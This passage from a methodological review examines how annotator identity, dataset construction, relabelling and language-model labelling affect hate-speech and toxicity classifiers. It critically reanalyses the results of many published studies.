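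Women's labels may have been harder to predict because they were noisier. Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, with an alpha of 0.47 against 0.49. There were also fewer women per comment, and the researchers drew ten ratings with replacement from those available. If a comment had three women and six men among its annotators, and individual opinions varied equally, the women's average would have about 60% more sampling variance than the men's, because ten draws from three women mostly repeat the same opinions. Using the same number of different men and women for every comment would show how much of the column effect remains.

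The classifiers trained on men's and women's labels were much alike. The words that most strongly signalled toxicity were largely the same in both, though they tended to have more weight in the classifiers trained on men's labels. Men also rated comments as slightly more toxic on average, by 0.043 points.

In the table reported by Binns and colleagues, both kinds of classifier missed more of the comments that women found toxic (57% to 58%) than of those that men found toxic (about 53% to 54%). The share of harmless comments wrongly flagged was only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on women's labels, and the researchers themselves report no real difference in this measure. These results give little support to their explanation that the classifiers are potentially unfair to women because they produce "more false positives" on women's labels. The distinction matters because a website would raise the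 cut-off to reduce false positives but lower it to reduce misses.

Classifiers trained on mixed labels flagged more toxic comments in every column, but also more harmless ones. If one comment in ten is toxic by women's labels, the mixed classifier flags 2.5 more toxic comments and 4.5 more harmless ones than the women's classifier in every thousand comments. This row effect may simply come from a greater tendency to flag comments of any kind.

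The bottom-right cell, where the mixed classifier is tested on mixed labels, probably comes from different comments or contains an error. A classifier flags the same comments whoever labelled them, so changing the test labels cannot change how many it flags. Yet the mixed classifier flagged a larger share of both toxic and harmless comments on mixed labels than on women's. On the same set of comments, this could happen only if far fewer counted as toxic under the mixed labels, and the other two classifiers' scores rule that out. Across the full three-by-three grid, the advantage of testing on the same kind of labels used in training is 0.023 in the share of toxic comments found, and this cell accounts for nearly all of it.

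### Annotators chosen by identity

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of annotators in the United States. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, giving 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments were chosen without regard to identity, a third because they mentioned African Americans, and a third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

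The pools hardly differed in overall strictness. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. But each identity pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale on about 12% of comments. In these cases, the identity pool's average was higher about as often as it was lower.

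Chance could produce many of these gaps. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, then more than a tenth of the time, the average ratings from two sets of five annotators from the same pool will differ by at least one point. Ratings of most comments probably varied less than that, but the study did not compare two halves of the same pool, which would have shown how much chance contributed.

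The researchers trained one BERT classifier on each pool's labels, using the share of annotators who called a comment toxic as the target. They tested the three classifiers, along with Perspective, on a synthetic test set, on HateCheck (a set of test cases for hate speech detectors) and on the original Civil Comments labels. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

| Classifier | Tested on HateCheck | Tested on Civil Comments | Tested on the synthetic set |
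|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ-trained | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| Control-trained | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| African American-trained | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

None of the test labels came from the three pools, so there are no matched cells and no way to calculate a diagonal advantage.

Of the three new classifiers, the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments, and the one trained on African American raters' labels was the opposite. So neither pool's labels were better for training in general. If Goyal and colleagues had used only one of these test sets, their conclusion about whose labels to collect could have depended on which one they chose.

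Part of the reason may be how the classifiers treated identity terms. The researchers checked whether each classifier ranked toxic comments without a given term above harmless comments that contained it. The LGBTQ-trained classifier did better than the control on "queer" and "homosexual" and slightly better on "gay". The African American-trained classifier did worse than the control on "gay" and "queer". A classifier that doesn't mistake harmless mentions of gay people for abuse should have an advantage on a test set full of such mentions. This would be a difference in ranking, which moving the cut-off cannot fix. But the researchers trained only one classifier per pool, so some of the smaller gaps could come from the random seed.

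Goyal and colleagues also conclude that a classifier trained on a small set of labels from a specialised pool can outperform one trained on much more data from ordinary annotators. Only the HateCheck result supports this, and on that test the control classifier also beat Perspective, by eight points. The annotators' identity therefore can't be the main reason the LGBTQ-trained classifier beat Perspective, although it may explain that classifier's further lead of almost five points over the control.

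The team has published every individual rating, and all three pools rated the same comments. So anyone could split the comments into training and test sets, train a classifier on each pool's labels, and test each classifier against all three pools' labels without collecting new ones.

### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

In another study, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three members of the targeted group ("insiders") and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 items. The items covered eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. They came from 2,520 machine-generated posts, which appeared alone or inside short conversations written by a language model.

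All annotators judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted. Members of that group (insiders) could consult their own reactions, while outsiders had to guess how other people would react. The insiders' combined label differed from the outsiders' on 27.5% of items. Outsiders more often called posts toxic that insiders considered harmless, especially posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw.

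Much of the 27.5% could again be due to chance. Agreement between annotators averaged an alpha of about 0.36 across the eight groups, and 40% of the items were toxic. If alpha describes yes-or-no labels and the probability of a toxic label varies smoothly between items (a beta distribution), two panels of three people from the same population would disagree on about 23% of items. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a real difference, because chance would not make outsiders stricter about some groups and more lenient about others.

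Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on three versions of the labels. They treated insiders' labels as correct, so all 669 test items have only insiders' labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy on insiders' labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Both, by majority vote | 74.9% |
| Insiders | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from training on human labels for this task, regardless of who provided them. Outsiders' labels raised accuracy by 8.0 points, and insiders' labels added another 2.9.

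That 2.9-point gain is about 19 test items. If the two classifiers gave different answers on a fifth of the items, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.7 points, so a true gap of zero would not be very surprising. The gap between insiders' labels and labels from both groups is only two items. The combined labels came from six annotators rather than three, which should have made them less noisy, so insiders' labels may have a larger advantage per annotator than the table shows.

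Even if the 2.9 points are real, this single column doesn't show whether training on insiders' labels makes a classifier better at predicting anyone's labels, perhaps because insiders don't have to guess, or only those of insiders. Testing both classifiers on the outsiders' labels of the same 669 items would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Attitudes and expertise

Demographic groups may be too broad to capture the differences between annotators that affect their labels. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 posts and complete three attitude questionnaires. Compared with moderate scorers, annotators who scored high on social dominance (a preference for hierarchy between groups) had about a fifth of the odds of calling a post sexist, as did those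 who scored high on hostility to women's demands. High scorers on right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to call posts sexist, but there was no clear effect among the very highest scorers. The difference between men and women was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that annotators' attitudes affect how well classifiers can predict their labels. They don't report separate scores for annotators with different attitudes, so their published results don't test this directly. They instead compare prompts with and without a description of the annotator's background and attitudes, which had an inconsistent effect. A short description raised the macro F1 of fine-tuned Flan-T5 from 63.8 to 65.8 but lowered that of fine-tuned Mistral from 59.2 to 52.6.

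The scores are also hard to reconcile with the annotators' agreement, which was barely above chance (alpha = 0.02). At that level, a classifier that reads only the text can match at most about 60% of individual labels, and macro F1 cannot be higher than accuracy. Yet Flan-T5 scored 63.8 without any information about the annotator. Scoring one classifier separately on each attitude group's labels would be a better test. If some groups' labels were more predictable than others, the grid would have a column effect.

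A diagonal advantage seems more likely when annotators differ in their political attitudes. According to *Who and What?*, earlier work by Sap and other researchers found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated texts in African American English as more toxic. These annotators rank the two kinds of text differently, rather than being stricter or more lenient overall, and a classifier could learn that ranking.

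Experts and amateurs also label differently. According to Goyal and colleagues, a 2016 study by Waseem found that amateur annotators were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to wrongly label content as racist or sexist. Calling those labels wrong assumes that the activists were right. Without that assumption, the finding could mean that amateurs had a lower threshold for calling content racist or sexist. Goyal and colleagues also cite a later finding that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black authors as sexist nearly twice as often as those associated with white authors, so expert labels can evidently pass on biases too.

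Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, trained classifiers on balanced sets of labels from different demographic groups. Performance differed significantly by the annotators' first language, age and education. These differences alone do not show that matching training and test annotators matters, because one group's labels may have been noisier or had a different positive rate. A different positive rate could affect the scores directly, since the paper used F1, which depends on how common positives are.

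A gap between groups can also reflect who did most of the labelling. In *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, Excell and Al Moubayed report that a BERT model attributed 67.7% of toxic comments to male annotators. They see this as a link between men and offensive words. But 66% of the Wikipedia annotators who identified as men or women were men. In a dataset with a similar imbalance, one would expect a figure close to 67.7% even without such a link.

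### Do the differences recur?

A group difference found in one dataset often fails to appear in another. *Who and What?* analysed annotators' characteristics and the language of the texts in four datasets of harmful language. In the two that the researchers compared directly, no characteristic such as age or gender had a clear effect on its own once the analysis allowed for each annotator's individual tendency. Some characteristics mattered in combination. In one dataset, for example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. The number of words with negative sentiment in a text was the only factor that had a clear effect in both datasets.

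The researchers also split the annotators of a third dataset at random into two halves with similar characteristics. Both halves had rated the same texts under the same instructions, but only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. Some of the others may have narrowly missed the threshold in one half, so this doesn't mean half the effects were false. Still, a grid built from one panel of women could look different with another panel recruited the same way.

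A score over all texts will also dilute differences between groups that appear only on certain texts. In the third dataset, women seemed to rate comments with slurs related to prostitution as more toxic than men did. Few comments contain such slurs, so even a large disagreement about them would barely change the overall diagonal advantage.

### Why groups are harder to compare than layouts

Because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a gender or an ethnicity, a gap between two groups' labels could also come from differences in age, education or reasons for doing the work. Statistical adjustment helps only with characteristics that the researchers recorded.

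Recruitment can also make labels differ between pools. For Goyal and colleagues' study, an outside company tested candidates on 50 questions, required a score of at least 75% and chose the highest scorers for each pool. If fewer people from one group applied, the company may have had to accept lower scores for that pool, and the pool's labels would then be noisier. Screening could also hide real disagreement, because it removes people whose view of toxicity differs from the answer key. The researchers tried to limit this by excluding ambiguous examples about the studied groups from the test.

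The annotators also knew that their identity had determined their pool. Someone recruited as an LGBTQ annotator may read comments with that role in mind and label them differently than they would in an ordinary task. The pools therefore differed in both their members and what those members had been told.

Unequal numbers of annotators and unequal agreement are easier to deal with. Researchers can use the same number of distinct annotators per text and the same amount of training data for each group. They can also shuffle the annotators into random groups of the same size and rebuild the grid many times. If the diagonal advantage for the real groups is no larger than it usually is for random ones, researchers have no reason from these data to think that matching the group matters. A larger advantage would show that the groups' labels differ in a way that classifiers can learn, but not that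 identity is the cause.

Some decisions don't require knowing why groups of annotators label differently. The operators of a forum for gay users may want a classifier that agrees with those users, whether their judgements come from their identity, their age or the kind of people who join the forum. The operators can compare classifiers on labels from a representative sample of users. They would need to know the cause only if they wanted to use labels from gay annotators outside the forum instead.

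## Do tests between separately built datasets answer the same question?

Researchers can also train a classifier on one published hate-speech dataset and test it on another, which requires no new labels. Scores usually fall, most often by 20 to 40 points of macro F1 according to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022). The experiments on layout, questions and annotators found differences of only a few points between training protocols. But published datasets differ in their texts as well as their labels, so the larger drop doesn't show that collection methods matter more than those experiments suggest.

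The differences start with how researchers find the texts. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets, of which 70 used Twitter, 15 used Facebook and 13 used comments on news sites. To build 73 of the datasets, researchers searched for keywords. For others, they collected posts by particular users or replies to particular accounts. Such choices can leave odd patterns in the data. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in a well-known dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. The words most strongly associated with hate speech in that dataset included "football" and "announcer".

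Definitions of hate speech also vary between datasets. Wang and colleagues found that 41 datasets had their own definition, 71 used an existing one and 23 had no reported definition.

### Separating texts from labels

Let *x* be a text and *y* its label. A dataset is a sample from the joint distribution of the two, which has two parts:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*)

P(*x*) describes which texts occur, so it depends on the platform, topics and sampling. P(*y* given *x*) describes how annotators label a text. For the label "toxic", it is the probability p used in the earlier examples. The annotation protocol affects only P(*y* given *x*). Kern and colleagues kept P(*x*) fixed by using the same tweets for all five layouts, but a test between published datasets changes both parts.

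In this invented example, either change alone produces the same drop:

| Texts | Share in original dataset | Share in new dataset | p under original guidelines | p under new guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 45% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Insults to a group | 25% | 15% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Insults to an individual | 20% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Sarcasm | 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A classifier trained on the original dataset flags both kinds of insult and nothing else. It matches 95% of the labels on the first three kinds of text and 55% on sarcasm, so its overall accuracy is 91%. If only the texts change, so that half are sarcastic, accuracy falls to 75%. If only the guidelines change, the classifier is usually wrong about insults to individuals, and accuracy also falls to 75%.

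Retraining on the new data would distinguish the two cases here. A retrained classifier would reach 0.89 if the guidelines had changed, but still only 0.75 if the texts had. In practice retraining is less informative, because the original classifier may not have learned to judge kinds of text that were missing from its training data, and training on the new texts would then help even if the guidelines hadn't changed.

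Positive rates can differ between datasets because one contains more hateful texts or because one has more lenient annotators. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) describes resampling every dataset to 30% hate speech to remove this difference. Resampling doesn't show where the difference came from, and it can change P(*y* given *x*). If annotators call one kind of text hateful half the time, and researchers keep all the positives but only half the negatives, the share of those texts labelled hateful rises to two thirds.

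### Recent tests in Polish, English and Portuguese

Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, fine-tuned two models on 800 items from BAN-PL, a collection of harmful content from the Polish site Wykop.pl. She tested them on comments from Facebook discussions of a controversy about one celebrity. Two language models had labelled these comments for misogyny, with an expert settling their disagreements. The scores are macro F1:

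| Model | Trained and tested on BAN-PL | Trained on BAN-PL, tested on misogyny | Trained and tested on misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

BERT's score fell by 0.307. But even the BERT model trained on the misogyny data reached only 0.753, so about 0.12 of the drop came from a harder test set. The other 0.185 reflects both the change from Wykop to Facebook and the change from general harm to misogyny. Gajewska leaves separating these two effects to future work.

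The errors suggest that the definition is not the whole explanation. A classifier trained on a broad definition of harm should flag comments that are rude but not misogynistic. HerBERT may have done this. Judging by its scores, it flagged about 120 of the 174 test comments, though only about 85 were positive. But BERT, trained on the same labels, flagged only about 60.

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) tested BERT on all six transfers among Davidson's tweets, HateXplain and HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants. The average ROC-AUC was 0.672. Further training on 2,000 human-labelled examples from the target dataset raised it to 0.891. They write that both the texts and the meaning of the label may change in a transfer, and their experiment does not separate these two changes.

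The conversion to yes-or-no labels created another difference between the datasets. If two annotators had called a Davidson tweet offensive and one had called it hateful, the tweet counted as hate. A HateXplain post with the same votes was left out, and a HateXplain post whose three annotators each chose a different label counted as not hate. Tweets with an "offensive" majority made up 69.8% of the hate examples from Davidson's data.

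Shubeli and colleagues also found a large drop inside a single dataset. They adapted BERT to HatEval using a language model's labels and 2,000 human ones. The two adapted classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of 0.871 and 0.865 on tweets held back from HatEval's training data, but only 0.657 and 0.683 on its official test set. Both sets of tweets presumably had the same guidelines, so conflicting definitions are an unlikely cause. Shubeli and colleagues note that tweets with certain hashtags or terms had different rates of hate labels in the official training and test sets. A classifier that had learned to rely on those terms would do badly on the official test. LLaMA-3's ROC-AUC, without any training on HatEval, fell only from 0.799 to 0.763.

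*ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for classifiers trained on each of four Portuguese datasets and tested on all four. Three of the datasets contain social media posts, and the fourth contains sentences about minorities written by a language model. Macro F1 averages 0.83 when the training and test data come from the same dataset and 0.54 when they come from different ones, a difference of 0.29. Among the three social media datasets alone, the difference is 0.11. A classifier trained on one of them, ToLD-BR, found only 10 of the 2,472 toxic sentences in the synthetic test set.

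Brito and colleagues conclude that detecting abuse on social media and detecting hatred of minorities are distinct tasks, but their grid can't show whether the texts or the labels make them distinct. One synthetic sentence, for example, is a polite question about whether Muslims' "history of conflicts" complicates their search for acceptance. If ToLD-BR's annotators would also have called it toxic, the classifier had not learned to recognise such sentences, but if they would have called it harmless, the classifier was applying their standard correctly.

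### Conflicting definitions or shortcuts?

One view is that classifiers transfer poorly because the datasets define hate speech differently. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, different criteria result in "essentially different tasks". For example, Waseem and Hovy's guidelines treat the use of a sexist or racist slur as a sign of hate speech, while Davidson's dataset separates hate speech from offensive language. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that classifiers overfit the definition behind their training data.

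*Hidden behind the obvious* reports that classifiers transfer better between datasets with similar class definitions. But they also transfer better between datasets with similar topics and search terms, so definitions may not matter most.

The other view is that classifiers learn shortcuts, meaning words that happen to appear alongside hate speech in one dataset but not in others. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that kept the labelling standard fixed. In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues found that flagging every tweet with a gendered word such as "mother" reached a macro F1 of 73% on an older sexism dataset. They also asked crowdworkers to change sexist tweets just enough to make them non-sexist. A simple word-based classifier scored about 90% on the original data and below 70% when the edited tweets were used as the non-sexist examples.

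Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, removed harmless comments on Wikipedia-specific topics from their Wikipedia training data. The classifier then performed better on other datasets and no worse on Wikipedia. They didn't relabel any comments, so this is good evidence that the mix of texts caused part of the original drop in performance between datasets.

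Training on many datasets at once also seems to help. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on 36 English datasets, then repeated the training, leaving out one dataset at a time. On the main yes-or-no task of five datasets, leaving out the target dataset lowered macro F1 by only five points on average. The other datasets still had conflicting definitions, but their variety may have made shortcuts less useful. This result is only loosely comparable to the usual drop of 20 to 40 points, because most earlier studies used smaller models and a single training dataset. Edman and colleagues suspect that different guidelines or collection methods explain some of their worst transfers, but they didn't test this.

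Other evidence for shortcuts is harder to interpret. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that some classifiers trained on implicit hate found only 44% to 50% of explicit hate, and attributes this to their reliance on style. But the classifiers trained on explicit hate found at least 99% of implicit hate, with many false alarms. If they had relied on explicit wording, they should have missed implicit hate.

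A word that looks like a shortcut is sometimes part of what a dataset defines as offensive. In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) flagged every tweet in OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, that contained one of 861 offensive terms. This rule reached a macro F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.83 for the best trained system. OLID's definition of offensive language includes profanity, so a classifier that looks for swear words is partly following the annotation guidelines. It would fail on a dataset that counts only attacks on people, both because it relies on swear words and because the two datasets define the label differently.

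### Relabelling the same texts

Statistical tests can sometimes separate the effect of different texts from the effect of different labelling without new labels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies such a test to a toxicity classifier whose accuracy on Civil Comments fell by 1.3% in a new sample. The test gave evidence that a change in texts had hurt accuracy (p = 0.00 after rounding) but none that a change in labelling had (p = 0.83). However, any such method needs similar texts in both samples. If one dataset has only football tweets and the other only Wikipedia discussions, the data don't show how one project's annotators would have labelled the other's texts.

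The direct solution is to ask people to relabel a sample of each dataset under the other's guidelines. Language models could do this more cheaply, but the labels would then also depend on how the models interpret the guidelines. Researchers have relabelled existing data for at least a decade. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Waseem relabelled 2,876 tweets from an earlier collection for a 2016 study.

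Samory and colleagues relabelled three sets of older tweets with a codebook based on psychological questionnaires about sexism. Five annotators judged each tweet, and it was labelled sexist if at least three of them found it sexist.

| Earlier label | Tweets relabelled | Sexist under the new codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sexism | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Benevolent sexism | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Neither sexist nor racist | 678 | 8 (1%) |

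Nearly all the changed labels went from sexist to non-sexist, so much of the difference may come from a stricter threshold for calling a tweet sexist. Some of it comes from a difference in what the label means, because the "hostile" set included abusive tweets that had nothing to do with the target's sex. Samory and colleagues call the earlier labels mistakes, which assumes that their codebook is the correct standard.

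They then trained classifiers on the relabelled tweets, but the classifiers still did poorly on texts from outside the training data. Since one codebook now covered all the datasets, conflicting definitions were no longer a likely cause of the poor results.

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, came closer to a full comparison. Crowdworkers relabelled texts from four sources using five definitions of harmful language. The researchers trained BERT on each source's original labels and tested it on both the original and the new labels. These are the accuracies of the classifier trained on Davidson's hate speech labels, for two of the definitions:

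| Test labels | Davidson, hate speech | Davidson, offensive language | Facebook posts | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| New, hate speech definition | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| New, toxicity definition | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Relabelling under the hate speech definition lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Under that same definition, accuracy was only five or six points lower on the other texts than on Davidson's hate speech sample. Changing the labels therefore affected this classifier more than changing the texts. Only the labels were new in the test on Davidson's own texts, although Korre and colleagues interpret the drop there as a sign that models may struggle with new data from the same source.

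The crowdworkers were given the hate speech definition from Davidson's paper, so the 18-point drop in the first column occurred with the same texts and nominally the same definition. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of labels that change, so at least 18% of the labels must have changed. Different annotators, different examples in the instructions or random error could be responsible. A stricter threshold can't be ruled out either, because the published results don't give the new positive rates.

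The table covers only classifiers trained on the original labels, so it can't show whether the new labels were harder to predict or had a different meaning. The description of the data is also ambiguous. It includes both five batches of 200 texts for each definition and 200 texts per definition, so part of the difference between definitions may come from different texts.

A better design would take a random sample from each of two datasets and have new annotators label both samples, with each annotator randomly assigned to one dataset's guidelines or the other's. Two separate groups would use each set of guidelines, so that researchers could estimate how many labels change by chance from how often the two groups disagree. They could then test any classifier on all four combinations of texts and guidelines.

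Even then, the share of the drop attributed to each change may depend on which change is made first. In the invented example, accuracy falls from 0.91 to 0.67 when both the texts and the guidelines change. Changing the texts first attributes 16 points to the texts and 8 to the guidelines, but changing the guidelines first reverses those figures. The new guidelines have less effect on the new texts because fewer of those texts insult individuals. Researchers should therefore report the results for both orders.

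The relabelled samples could be small and still detect large effects. If a fifth of the labels changed, 300 texts would give a standard error of about 2.6 points for the change in accuracy. That is precise enough to detect a drop like the one on Davidson's texts, but not a difference of one or two points.

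## What changes when language models supply the labels?

Developers can use a language model instead of people to label their texts. The model and its prompt then form an annotation protocol like any other, and small changes to the prompt can change the labels more than layout changed human annotators' labels. When tested on human labels, classifiers trained on machine labels range from much worse to slightly better than those trained on human labels. None of the studies behind these results tested all four combinations of human and machine labels for training and testing, so the size of any advantage from training and testing on the same kind of label is unknown.

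### What takes the place of layout, order and fatigue

A developer decides whether to ask about hate speech and offensive language in one prompt or in separate prompts, a choice similar to using one screen or two for human annotators. If both questions share a prompt, the developer must also choose which comes first. Another choice is how many texts to put in each prompt. Reiter and colleagues found that putting six tweets in a prompt cut the cost by about 76%, but each tweet then appears alongside five others, which may affect the model's answer. This is the closest equivalent to the effect of tweet order on people. Fatigue has no direct counterpart, because the model processes each prompt independently.

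Some developers also ask the model how confident it is, a question that was not in the five layouts for human annotators. Finally, developers choose a model instead of recruiting annotators.

Kern and colleagues' 2023 layout experiment left open whether language models would show such effects. In 2026, Reiter and colleagues tested this on the same 3,000 tweets.

### Seven models and twelve prompt designs

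The experiment varied three features of the prompt. The prompt asked about offensive language first, hate speech first, or each separately. It contained one tweet or six, and it either did or did not ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Combining these options gave twelve designs, all with the same definitions. Seven models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, three Llama models and two Mistral models) labelled every tweet three times under each design, which gave 755,999 usable labels for each of the two questions.

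The table shows how each choice moved the positive rate, in percentage points. The range across the seven models is in brackets.

| Change to the prompt | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offensive language first (instead of separately) | +2.7 (−0.1 to +6.8) | +2.3 (−5.5 to +11.7) |
| Both questions together, hate speech first (instead of separately) | +1.1 (−2.2 to +5.0) | −0.7 (−8.8 to +3.8) |
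| Request for a confidence score | +2.3 (−0.3 to +4.6) | −1.0 (−12.3 to +2.7) |
| Six tweets per prompt instead of one | −5.9 (−20.0 to +0.3) | +1.8 (−4.2 to +11.0) |

Putting six tweets in a prompt raised the hate speech rate for three models and lowered it for four, which is the main reason the average changes in that rate are small. A developer therefore can't use the effect measured on one model to correct the labels from another.

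The choice of model mattered at least as much for hate speech. On average across the designs, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8%. Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the rate ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A researcher who used one combination and considered only sampling error would report a margin of error of about ±1.7 points. Including the variation between runs, designs and models widens the margin to ±17.7 points.

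Reiter and colleagues compared this with the human layouts using only the six designs without a confidence request. The standard deviation between designs was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures, respectively. The comparison is loose because the human annotators never saw six tweets at once and the models never worked through separate rounds.

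One weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, also inflates the machine figures. The published effects for each model suggest that, ignoring interactions between the three choices, it accounts for about two thirds of the variation between all twelve designs for offensive language and half of it for hate speech. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 3.0 points for offensive language, no larger than the human figure of 3.3, and about 3.8 points for hate speech, still above the human figure of 2.7.

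Human results did not predict the direction of the effects on the models either. Putting both questions together lowered the rate at which people labeled text offensive by six points, but raised the models' rate on average. Testing a task on people first may reveal an unclear definition, but it won't show how a particular model will respond to the layout.

### Why repeating a prompt does not test it

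Developers often check a model's labels by running the same prompt again. Reiter and colleagues found high agreement between repeated runs, with a median kappa of 0.91. When they changed the design but not the model, the median fell to 0.76. Agreement with the human majority label was 0.54. Random variation between runs can't explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common answer over three runs, which removes some of that variation.

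A repeated run uses the same prompt, so any shift the prompt causes appears both times. Suppose a model calls a contested tweet hateful with probability 0.98 under one design and 0.02 under another. Two runs of the same design agree 96% of the time, while runs of different designs agree 4% of the time. Agreement between repeats depends on how close each probability is to 0 or 1, not on whether the two designs give the same probability. Developers can push it towards 100% by turning off the randomness in the model's answers.

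Llama 4 was the most consistent model in the experiment between runs, with a mean kappa of 0.97, but its mean kappa between designs was 0.77. GPT-5.4 was slightly less consistent between runs, at 0.93, but more consistent between designs, at 0.84.

Having a model label the same comments again also misses errors unrelated to the prompt's layout. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had already rated. When Haiku labelled a sample of about 60,000 comments again, only 2.4% of its answers changed (a kappa of 0.93). Yet it called 22% of all the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% for the crowd, and it was especially likely to flag comments that address someone. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single crowdworker, the figures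 were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

A different threshold can't explain this. Yue also set the thresholds of seven language models so that each flagged as many comments as the crowd did. All seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none. The models rank the comments differently from the crowd, and a classifier can learn this difference because the words are in the text. A classifier trained on Haiku's labels would therefore probably do better on those labels than on the crowd's, though Yue did not train one.

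### Did stated confidence flag the labels that changed?

A model's confidence partly indicated which of its labels depended on the annotation design. Reiter and colleagues tested whether confidence was lower for tweets whose label changed between designs. They used ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a tweet whose label changed had lower confidence than one whose label did not. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for both questions, so a developer could find many of its unstable labels by looking at the least confident ones. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored only 0.74 for hate speech, although 29.5% of its labels changed.

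A model's stated confidence predicted its agreement with human annotators less accurately than its agreement with its own labels under another design. The average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement was 16 to 22 points for an individual human annotator and 5 to 6 points for the same model.

Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores cannot replace a comparison of designs. For the better models, this may understate how useful the scores are for finding doubtful labels, but it is right for estimates of how common hate speech is. Low confidence doesn't show which way a label would move, and asking for confidence itself changes the labels. The scores also depend on the prompt's layout. Putting the same tweets in prompts six at a time lowered average confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points.

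Reiter and colleagues did not train any classifiers, so their results do not show how much of this variation would survive training.

### Relabelling with GPT-4o

In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) replaced some human labels with machine labels in four harmful speech datasets, first in the training data only and then in the test data too. They trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on 500 carefully checked texts. For each mistake, they found the most similar training texts that carried the same wrong label and had GPT-4o relabel them. They relabelled 49% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets but only 6% of Davidson's.

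They then tested each classifier on the other three datasets, which makes twelve experiments. These are the average F1 scores:

| | Tested on original labels | Tested on relabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on original labels** | 0.763 | Not tested |
| **Trained on relabelled data** | 0.743 | 0.760 |

In eleven of the twelve experiments, classifiers trained on relabelled data scored higher when the test data were relabelled too, by 1.8 points on average. The exception was the classifier trained on a dataset by Founta and other researchers and tested on Davidson's. It scored 0.824 with the relabelled test data and 0.829 with the original labels.

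This gain may come from relabelled test data that is easier to predict, rather than from matching the training and test labels. GPT-4o may have corrected random errors, or applied its own standard more consistently than the crowdworkers applied theirs. Either would raise any classifier's score, which is a column effect. If the classifiers trained on the original labels also gained 1.8 points on the relabelled test data, the empty cell would be 0.780 and the diagonal advantage would be zero. If they gained nothing, the cell would be 0.763 and the advantage would be about 0.9 points.

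The gain was largest where GPT-4o had relabelled the most. It was 3.4 points on Waseem and Hovy's test data and 0.6 on Davidson's. Both explanations predict this pattern. Almohaimeed and colleagues already had the classifiers and test data they needed to fill the empty cell. They chose the best version of each training set by hand after looking at the results, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

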